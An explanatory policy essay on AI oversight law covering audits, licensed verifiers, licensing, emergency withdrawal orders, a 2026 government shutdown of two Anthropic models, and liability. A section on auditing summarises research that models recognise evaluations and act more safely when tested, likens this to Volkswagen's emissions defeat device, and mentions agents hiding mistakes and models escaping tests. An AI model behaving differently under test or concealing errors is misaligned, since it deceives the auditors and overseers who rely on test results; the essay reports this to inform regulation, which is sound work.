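An auditor in Illinois will mostly check whether a company did what it promised. If the company's framework commits it to testing whether each model can help with biological weapons before release, the auditor can ask for the test records and compare their dates with the release date. But if the framework commits the company only to "consider appropriate testing", the company can pass the audit by discussing testing in a short meeting.

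### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. They would also need an independent verification organisation to assess whether their framework, governance and precautions are adequate. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, traces the idea of independent verification to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They suggested that the government set the goals while licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to reach them.

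A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors, and how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The developer would then choose and pay a licensed verifier. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the verifier would have access to unredacted materials and records at any time. King adds that the verifier would report every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report first.

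The verifier would assess whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines these as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The natural way to apply this is to compare expected values:

B > p × L

Here B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss if it happens. For example, if a verifier expects a model to bring $300 billion in benefits and thinks a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the model meets the standard at any probability below 3 percent. Under this reading, the verifier would have to call a 2 percent chance of such a catastrophe acceptable, though many people would consider it intolerable.

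Nobody can estimate p within a factor of ten for a kind of accident that has never happened, and the bill's definition contains no method for valuing lives or deciding whose benefits count. So two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. The developer picks the verifier, and would have some idea beforehand which conclusion each was likely to reach.

A bad finding would have limited consequences unless a catastrophe seemed imminent. The verifier would recommend corrections, and the Under Secretary would have to write regulations on when corrective action is mandatory. If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue an emergency order. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verifier approach, wants Congress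 to give the government more tools between recommendations and emergency orders, so that officials can push companies to close gaps early.

Verifiers would have their own reason to be strict, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer had failed to make it. This would encourage verifiers to record every flaw they find. Some would probably protect themselves by listing trivial flaws too, which would make serious warnings easier to overlook.

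King expects competition to improve the verifiers' work further, since no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but a developer might also avoid one with a reputation for finding problems. The threat of revocation works only when a failure comes to light, so a lax verifier could do well for years if the models it passed happened not to cause a catastrophe. These risks seem to be why the bill would have the head of the Government Accountability Office report every year on the verifiers' independence from the industry.

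California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, would have had the state's Attorney General license private bodies to certify AI developers voluntarily. Developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage for as long as they stayed certified. Each body would have largely set its own standard, in a plan subject to the Attorney General's approval. Such a scheme appeals most to companies that expect to be sued, and a reckless company that ignored the threat of lawsuits could have ignored certification too.

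AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would regulate AI auditors and leave the content of audits to other laws. As proposed, it would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take complaints about misconduct. Companies would still choose and pay their auditors. Enrolment is much weaker than a licence that depends on an official's judgement of the auditor's methods, but the state would know who is doing the work. It could also help with Illinois-style audits, which few firms have a track record of doing.

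### The November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act

Trahan's 19 November outline would change what the bill requires as well as how it treats state laws. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Companies do this work internally before they release anything, so a report at release would come too late to warn anyone. California's quarterly summaries might reveal some of it, but only if the developer has assessed the risk.

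Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of state laws it wanted the July version to preempt. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the outline would preempt only state laws less protective than the federal one.

Somebody would have to decide which law is more protective. The final federal law might cover every loss of control and allow ten days for a report, while Illinois allows three days but covers only losses of control that cause death or injury. A company that wanted to follow one set of rules would need to know which applied. SB 53 already has one way to settle this, which is to let California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's own. A developer may then comply with California's incident rules by following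 the federal one.

Whistleblower protection could end up missing from both federal and state rules. The discussion draft before the FRONTIER Act included it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the sponsors' summary of the July bill doesn't list a section on it. Trahan had not released the full text of the rewrite by the end of November, so the protection may return.

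### What happened when Gujarat stopped companies choosing their auditors

Some of the best evidence on outside audits comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required many polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the pollution regulator. As in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the company chose and paid the auditor.

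Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the regulator over two years, they randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules and left the rest under the old system. Plants under the new rules no longer chose their auditors. Instead, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

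Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings, and a suspicious number of these were just under the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements found that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Those who worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more honestly under the new ones, so bad incentives explain more of the false reports than a few dishonest firms do.

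The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator could impose heavy penalties on extreme violators, so honest reports gave those plants a reason to clean up. Because the researchers changed the choice of auditor, the source of payment, the checks and the bonuses together, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

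### How much of this carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest applies to AI auditing, where it may be worse. An auditor in Gujarat that lost one plant could look for work at hundreds of others. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act might have only two or three possible clients, and losing one of two clients would cut its income by perhaps half. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act forbid auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, but an auditor with no shares in a developer can still want to be hired again the next year.

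A government could copy the remedy. Each developer would pay a fee into a fund, and an official would assign the auditor and pay it from the fund. Random assignment might be impractical with so few qualified firms, because the one with expertise in biological weapons could be assigned to a developer whose models mainly pose a hacking risk. Officials could instead pick from a shortlist of suitable firms and change the auditor every few years. Under either arrangement, the developer could not replace an auditor for being honest.

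Repeat measurements are harder to apply to AI. A second technician can return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant against the same legal limit. An AI compliance audit can be repeated in a similar way, because a second auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised. But when verifiers judge whether the precautions are adequate, they are estimating the chance of something that has never happened. A second verifier's disagreement doesn't show that the first one lied, and if officials punished every disagreement, verifiers would learn to copy each other.

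Another problem is that AI models may behave differently when they detect a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to identify which came from tests. Given one of each at random, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time. The human comparison group reached 92 percent. These models were from early 2025, and newer ones are likely to be better at recognizing tests.

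A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. The rate of covert action in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across the test scenarios. However, the trained models also recognised more often that they were in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert action. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside the laboratory, so an auditor who saw only the 0.4 percent figure might overestimate how safe the model was.

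Car regulators have dealt with a product that could detect tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The scheme came to light after researchers measured the cars' emissions in ordinary driving.

An AI auditor could do something similar by comparing a model's test results with records of its ordinary work, including its work inside the company. The FRONTIER Act's right of access would help. The method catches behaviour that is already happening, such as an agent regularly hiding its mistakes. It would miss a model that behaves well until it gets an unusual opportunity, because the records would show nothing wrong. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software and could explain it to investigators, but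 an AI developer may not know that its model has learned in training to behave differently when tested.

### What weak rules can do by themselves

Some people who want a ban on superintelligence also support laws like SB 53, though they expect little direct benefit from them. In SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that the leading developers had published safety frameworks before any law required it, but it acted because some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. The law therefore changes little for a careful company, except that the company can no longer quietly stop publishing its framework.

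The stronger argument for these rules is that they could expose warning signs. Before AI does something catastrophic, it may do something frightening but limited, such as escaping from a test or helping someone who almost succeeds in making a weapon. A company has commercial reasons to keep such an incident quiet. If it must report the incident, or if an employee can report it safely, officials and voters might learn of the danger in time to demand stricter rules. Published test results could also alert them before an accident happens.

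Incident reporting works only if a warning comes before the disaster, somebody at the company notices it, and the law covers it. It depends on luck more than disclosure or audits do, because a dangerous model might cause no incident until it is too late. Lawmakers can at least make the law cover far more of the early warnings by changing "loss of control causing death or bodily injury" to "loss of control".

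Weak rules also build capacity that stricter rules, including a training ban, would need. Illinois officials will learn from registration who the large developers are, and the FRONTIER Act's new Under Secretary would have to hire staff who can recognise a bad safety assessment. An agency that sets safety standards would also publish good practice for companies to adopt. It would be the obvious body to hold any later powers, though legislators might never grant them. Some proposals build capacity with no clear use at present. For example, a duty to announce large training runs in advance would achieve little unless officials could respond.

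One serious concern about mandatory frameworks is that companies may write them too vaguely to be binding. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model with a certain hacking ability until outside testers have confirmed its safeguards. Another promises to "take appropriate measures in light of the circumstances". Both then release similar models without outside testing. The first has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty, while the second has complied. Lawyers for a company with a specific framework will notice this and may advise making it vaguer. Under SB 53, the company would only have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

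Fear of public embarrassment may prevent some of this, because journalists and rival companies can compare the old version with the new one. The FRONTIER Act would go further by making the Under Secretary write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. For instance, companies could be required to name the test result at which they will hold back a release, which would give auditors something definite to check.

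A law that makes companies publish their results on a particular test also gives them a reason to train their models to do well on it, whether or not the models become safer. Officials can respond by changing the tests or keeping some of them secret, though secrecy makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

Even a company that fully complies still decides for itself whether to release a model. A large developer in California could publish an assessment that its new model might help cause a catastrophe and release the model the same day, if its own framework allowed it.

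## Requiring approval before release, and ordering a model withdrawn

A government that doesn't want AI companies to decide alone when a model is safe enough can require official approval before release, which is called licensing. Alternatively, it can let companies release models freely and order them to withdraw any that prove dangerous. The United States has no licensing law for AI models. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to force two Anthropic models offline for 18 days, and Congress is now considering powers designed for the purpose.

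### Approval in advance, step by step

A licensing system normally has four steps. The developer submits the model and evidence about it, officials test it, an official approves or refuses it, and the developer can appeal a refusal. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, covers submission and testing in detail but does not provide for an approval decision or an appeal.

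The bill would apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. They would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and give the department whatever it needed to run the tests, which could include the code, training data and weights. The duty would begin when a developer took steps to start a training run, so officials could examine a model long before release. The department would also hold copies of some of the industry's most valuable files, which could then be stolen from the department as well as from the developer.

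The department would then run classified tests to estimate how likely the model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Its testers would have to attack the model's safeguards at least as skilfully as criminals would. The bill's list of incidents includes loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and deception of the model's operators. It also includes "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. Laboratory tests can show whether a model helps someone attack a simulated power grid, but not how it would affect the labour market.

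After the tests, the developer would receive a formal report on the risks. The bill has no passing mark, so a developer could legally release a model that the report described as dangerous. The developer would only have to take part in the programme and supply what the department requested. A developer that released a model without doing so would owe at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

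Officials might still be able to delay a release. The bill has no deadline for finishing the tests and doesn't define when a developer has participated enough, so the department could keep asking for more material. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the combination of compulsory disclosure and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme" and expects it to become active regulation. It also notes that the bill provides no new funding, which makes slow testing more likely.

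The bill calls only for licensing to be studied. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements based on its test results. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

To turn this into a licence, Congress would need to add a standard for refusal, say who has to prove that a model meets it, set a deadline, and decide what happens if the office misses it. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within a fixed period, initially 60 days. Since 1962, companies have had to wait for the agency's approval. An understaffed AI office would let models through unexamined if a missed deadline counted as approval, and would hold up the whole industry if it counted as refusal. An appeal would need a judge or panel with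 clearance to see the classified results, because otherwise the developer would be arguing against evidence that nobody at the hearing could discuss.

### Testing for rare dangers

Even a well-staffed office would make many mistakes if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 2 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. On average, it will block 1.8 of the 2 dangerous models and 9.8 of the 98 harmless ones. The harmless share of the blocked models is

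9.8 / (9.8 + 1.8) = 0.84

or about 84 percent. Meanwhile, a dangerous model still has a one in ten chance of passing. After 1,000 such models, officials would have approved about two dangerous ones.

| Test, applied to 100 models of which 2 are dangerous | Harmless models blocked | Dangerous models passed | Harmless share of blocked models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 9.8 | 0.2 | 84% |
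| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 35% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 30% | 29.4 | 0.02 | 94% |
| First test run twice, block only if both flag | 1.0 | 0.4 | 38% |

If officials make the same kind of test stricter, as in the table's third row, they miss fewer dangerous models but block far more harmless ones. Repeating the test, as in the last row, clears most of the harmless models but nearly doubles the number of dangerous ones that pass. The last row also assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. Real tests would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the second would correct less than the table shows.

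The test may be worth having even though 84 percent of the models it blocks are harmless. It stops 1.8 dangerous models and delays 9.8 harmless ones, so it does more good than harm if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 5.4 times as much damage as delaying a harmless one. If the danger is a catastrophe, the release could do thousands of times as much damage as the delay. But then the dangerous models that pass the test also matter much more, and a licence might mislead people into thinking that a model is safe.

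Dangerous behaviour can also be rare within a single model. To be 95 percent confident that a model's failure rate is no higher than p, testers need about 3/p requests without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, they need about three million. A model that passes this test and handles 100 million requests a day could still fail up to 100 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, which is least likely when an attacker is looking for requests that nobody thought to test.

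Nobody knows how often an approval test for AI models would be wrong. Developers and officials would learn that a model had been wrongly blocked only if someone examined it again, so an appeal or a second test is also a way to measure the first test's error rate.

### The evidence from drug approval

Drug regulators have faced this trade-off for decades, and economists have tried to measure it. Congress tightened US drug law in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. From then on, companies had to prove that a new drug worked, in addition to proving that it was safe.

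In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman reported that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. A model he fitted to the earlier years, using the size and growth of the drug market, predicted no such fall. He also looked for an offsetting benefit. If the old system had let in many useless drugs, doctors should have tried them and then stopped prescribing them, so sales of new drugs should have held up better after 1962. He found little sign of this and concluded that the law had cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending.

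Critics disputed both halves of the calculation. New drug introductions had been falling since a peak in the late 1950s, before Congress acted, so chemists may have run out of easy discoveries. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins, in a 1975 comment, objected to Peltzman's use of sales to measure benefits. Doctors often can't tell from their own patients whether a drug works, because many people recover anyway. The FDA's later review of drugs it had cleared for safety alone before 1962 supports the critics on this point. By 1984, the agency had judged about 30 percent of some 3,400 products ineffective.

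Britain did not require proof of effectiveness until the 1970s, so comparing the two countries helps to separate the American law's effect from a general shortage of discoveries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. So the law probably reduced innovation, but it accounted for much less than the whole sixfold fall.

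Later studies examined the effects of faster approval. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to deadlines for its reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that turned out to be unsafe. However, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later. Funding more reviewers seems a safer way to speed up approval than setting deadlines alone.

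Peltzman compared a strict licensing system with a milder one, not with no licensing. Under the milder system, set up by the 1938 law, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more evidence. Peltzman's results are therefore a warning about the harm of demanding more proof, but they are little help in deciding whether to have an approval system at all.

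Some differences between AI and drugs weaken the case for requiring approval, and others strengthen it. A drug trial measures the effect on thousands of patients before approval. AI testers have nothing as reliable, so regulators will more often approve a harmful model or block a safe one. But a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. A model that helps to make a biological weapon could kill people who have never used it, and that harm wouldn't show up in the model's sales. The drug evidence is most relevant to the harm done by delay, because blocking an AI model can also deprive people of something useful. Officials tend to underrate this harm, since the public blames them for a disaster they allowed and rarely hears about a benefit they delayed.

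### The Trump administration's objection

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, argues against licensing on innovation grounds. It credits the country's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order instead asks officials to design a voluntary scheme. A developer could ask whether its model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency would decide. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

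An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The cut makes sense if delay is the main worry, because a new model can lose much of its commercial lead in three months. But the scheme is voluntary, so reckless developers can decline to join.

The order provides that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. News reports have described the order as ruling out mandatory licensing, but this provision doesn't prevent an agency from requiring a licence under another law, and a later section leaves agencies' existing powers intact. The Commerce Department required a licence ten days after Trump signed the order.

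### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The letter required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Foreign persons included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

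*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script was querying Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59pm.

The government gave its reasons piecemeal. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through others. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials also feared hostile users could get around the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to do this. At a House hearing in July, which S&P Global (2026)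 covered, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not, as some reports had implied, on a phone call. He said the government makes its own assessments, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is responsible for them.

Anthropic replied on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It wrote that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that other public models could produce the same results, that no safeguard in the industry is perfect, and that nobody could release a frontier model if a weakness of this kind justified a recall. The company still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent,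 fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 listed US companies and agencies to receive Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the remaining controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests in ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for research.

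Outsiders can't easily judge whether the shutdown was justified. Anthropic tested the Amazon findings against eight other models and reported that each could reproduce the most serious result, but it had an obvious interest in that answer. It also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the office Kessler named as the government's assessor didn't share the fear that the safeguards were weak, at least by the end of June. The government may have had other intelligence about who was trying to use the models, but it has not published an assessment that would settle the matter.

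### What went wrong with the procedure

Anthropic received almost no formal notice. According to Bove, Politico reported that the administration had earlier asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. So the letter may not have been a complete surprise, but a request to withdraw a product is different from a written account of what is wrong with it. With such an account and a few days' warning, Anthropic might have built the new filter without a shutdown. But the weakness would have stayed open during those days, which is the government's best argument for acting first.

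Four House members, two from each party, put these points to Lutnick on 18 June. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic and whether the company had a chance to fix it. It also asked whether other models had the same ability, and what would have to change for the department to lift the order. The question about other models matters most when weighing the evidence, because withdrawing a model does not protect anyone from an ability that attackers can get elsewhere for free.

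After receiving the letter, Anthropic could apply for a licence or negotiate. Kessler told the House that such notices, known as "is informed" letters, don't need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. A company can sue, but Bove points out that Anthropic had reasons to avoid open hostility because it depended on federal contracts and was preparing to go public. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later.

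The legal basis was also doubtful. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the use of export law as unprecedented. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, never the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it stated in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

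The department could reply that access lets rivals distil the model. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from compiled software, yet the rules exempt compiled software from the same provision. The essay also notes that the letter restricted every foreigner, although the rule it cited covers military intelligence users from a limited set of countries.

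That mismatch shows why powers written for another purpose can be clumsy. Export law distinguishes people by nationality, but the concern was hacking. An order limited to certain uses of the model might have let translators and students keep using it. But because the company couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, a rule about foreigners cut off millions of Americans.

The episode also made the voluntary scheme look closer to a requirement. Kessler told the House that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the path in the executive order. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its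 GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI called such reviews unsustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a de facto licensing regime. This seems largely right. A company that expects a shutdown if it releases a model without consulting officials will consult them. It then bears much of the burden of licensing but lacks protections that a licensing law could provide, such as a published standard to meet and a formal refusal it could appeal.

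### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Two of the four who wrote to Lutnick, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency provisions address many of the questions the four raised in their letter. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover every frontier developer, regardless of revenue.

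| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the order | The Secretary gives notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent |
| Day 0 | A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it |
| By day 10 | The developer may request a hearing |
| Within 30 days of the request | The Secretary must decide, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order |
| Day 45 at the latest | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one |
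| After a final order | It lasts 90 days and is renewable, and the developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington |

Each order would have to describe the danger and specify what would end the restriction, including any repair that would be enough. The Secretary could limit the order to particular users or purposes, which would avoid shutting off everyone, the problem with Fable. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't evade the order by distilling a replacement. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

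Judicial review would offer less protection than it appears to. Except on constitutional claims, no judge could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The Commerce Department would itself hold the hearing that precedes a final order, possibly before an officer chosen by the Secretary. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, well within the 45 days of a provisional order, so the same events could happen under the new law without any court examining the evidence. A judge who did review a final order could overturn it only if it was unreasonable or unlawful, so disagreeing with it would not be enough.

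The Act is also meant to stop officials from using powers in other laws to get around its limits. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter cited the risk of foreign military intelligence users. A future Secretary could write a similar letter without the words "catastrophic risk" and argue that the limit didn't apply. Congress could close this gap by basing the limit on what an order does to a model instead of the reason officials give for it.

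The AI Kill Switch Act would punish disobeying an order twice as heavily as the FRONTIER Act would, but its revenue test makes its coverage much narrower. It would not cover a company that had built a dangerous model but sold nothing, though an order under the FRONTIER Act could stop that company.

### Anthropic's draft and the role of a judge

Anthropic has since circulated its own bill privately in Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. Other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control would cause harm above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds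 for casualties and damage.

The company has an obvious interest in a high bar because it just lost 18 days of sales. By the company's account of the Amazon findings, the government could not have met this bar in June. The draft also lists fewer dangers than the FRONTIER Act, which includes chemical and nuclear weapons. As Baker Botts describes the draft, a judge could not halt a model for helping someone make nerve gas.

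Requiring a judge's agreement is still a reasonable idea. Officials would have to write down their evidence before the shutdown, and someone who didn't work for them would read it. American judges can already issue temporary restraining orders within hours, and in urgent cases without hearing the other side first. A draft that allowed this would be nearly as fast as an order from the Secretary, which weakens the usual objection that a judge would cause delay. The harder problem is that few judges can assess a claim about a model's abilities, and one who is unsure might approve everything or nothing. A small panel of judges with security clearance and their own technical advisers would help.

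None of these powers would work well on a model whose weights are already public. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on computers that it or its business partners controlled. If it had published the weights, anyone with enough hardware could have kept a copy running. The FRONTIER Act's orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act together with them, but not someone who had downloaded the model independently. For open models, approval in advance may therefore be the only control that works, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts publishing a model's weights as deployment.

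## Using liability and insurance instead of rules set in advance

Licensing and emergency orders both depend on officials who can judge how dangerous a model is. Liability leaves that judgement to the developer. A developer that expects to pay damages when its model causes harm has a reason to prevent that harm in whatever way it finds cheapest. American courts already handle most accidents through liability, so developers face some liability even if Congress never passes an AI law.

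### Negligence and strict liability

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in hacking damage, an expected loss of $10 million. A safeguard that halves the chance is worth $5 million. A developer that has to pay for the damage will buy the safeguard if it costs $4 million and skip it if it costs $6 million. Both decisions are right for society, and no official needs to know that the safeguard exists.

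Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) shows that both rules lead to the same precautions if courts set the standard of care correctly. Under negligence, a court would expect a reasonable developer to buy the $4 million safeguard, so the developer buys it to avoid liability.

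But even with the safeguard, $5 million of expected harm remains. If the developer would earn $7 million from the model before safety costs, strict liability makes the release unprofitable, because the developer would have to pay $9 million for the safeguard and the remaining harm. Under negligence, the developer pays only the $4 million for the safeguard, so it releases the model and the victims bear the expected harm. For this reason, Shavell finds that negligence allows too much of a risky activity even when everyone takes proper care.

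This reasoning depends on the developer's earnings reflecting the model's full value. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence partly because it takes better account of benefits to other people. If users gain another $20 million that the developer can't charge them for, the model is worth $27 million in total, but strict liability would still stop it to avoid $9 million in costs.

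In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil prefers strict liability. He compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law already applies strict liability to such "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when people are careful.

Strict liability also spares victims from proving what the developer did wrong. A court may never learn, for example, that engineers ignored strange results halfway through training. Ramakrishnan would ease this burden in negligence cases by borrowing a rule from product liability. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong, the victim could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. That would bring negligence close to strict liability for the worst malfunctions.

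### When liability works better than advance rules

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) compares the two approaches on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and how much each approach costs to run.

Developers know their own models better than any official does, which seems to favour liability. However, Ramakrishnan warns that liability, like a rule triggered by test results, discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because a plaintiff could use whatever they find as evidence. Liability could therefore leave developers knowing less about their models, which would weaken the case for it. The disclosure duties in state laws counter this only where they require companies to investigate risks.

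How likely a developer is to be sued depends on the kind of harm. A customer whose AI agent deletes her files knows whom to sue, but the victims of a cyberattack may never find out who attacked them, let alone which model the attacker used. If only one victim in four could trace the harm to the developer, the developer would expect to pay for only a quarter of the damage.

Liability costs less to run than rules set in advance when accidents are rare, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year. But with only a few frontier developers to inspect, the savings would be small compared with the possible harm.

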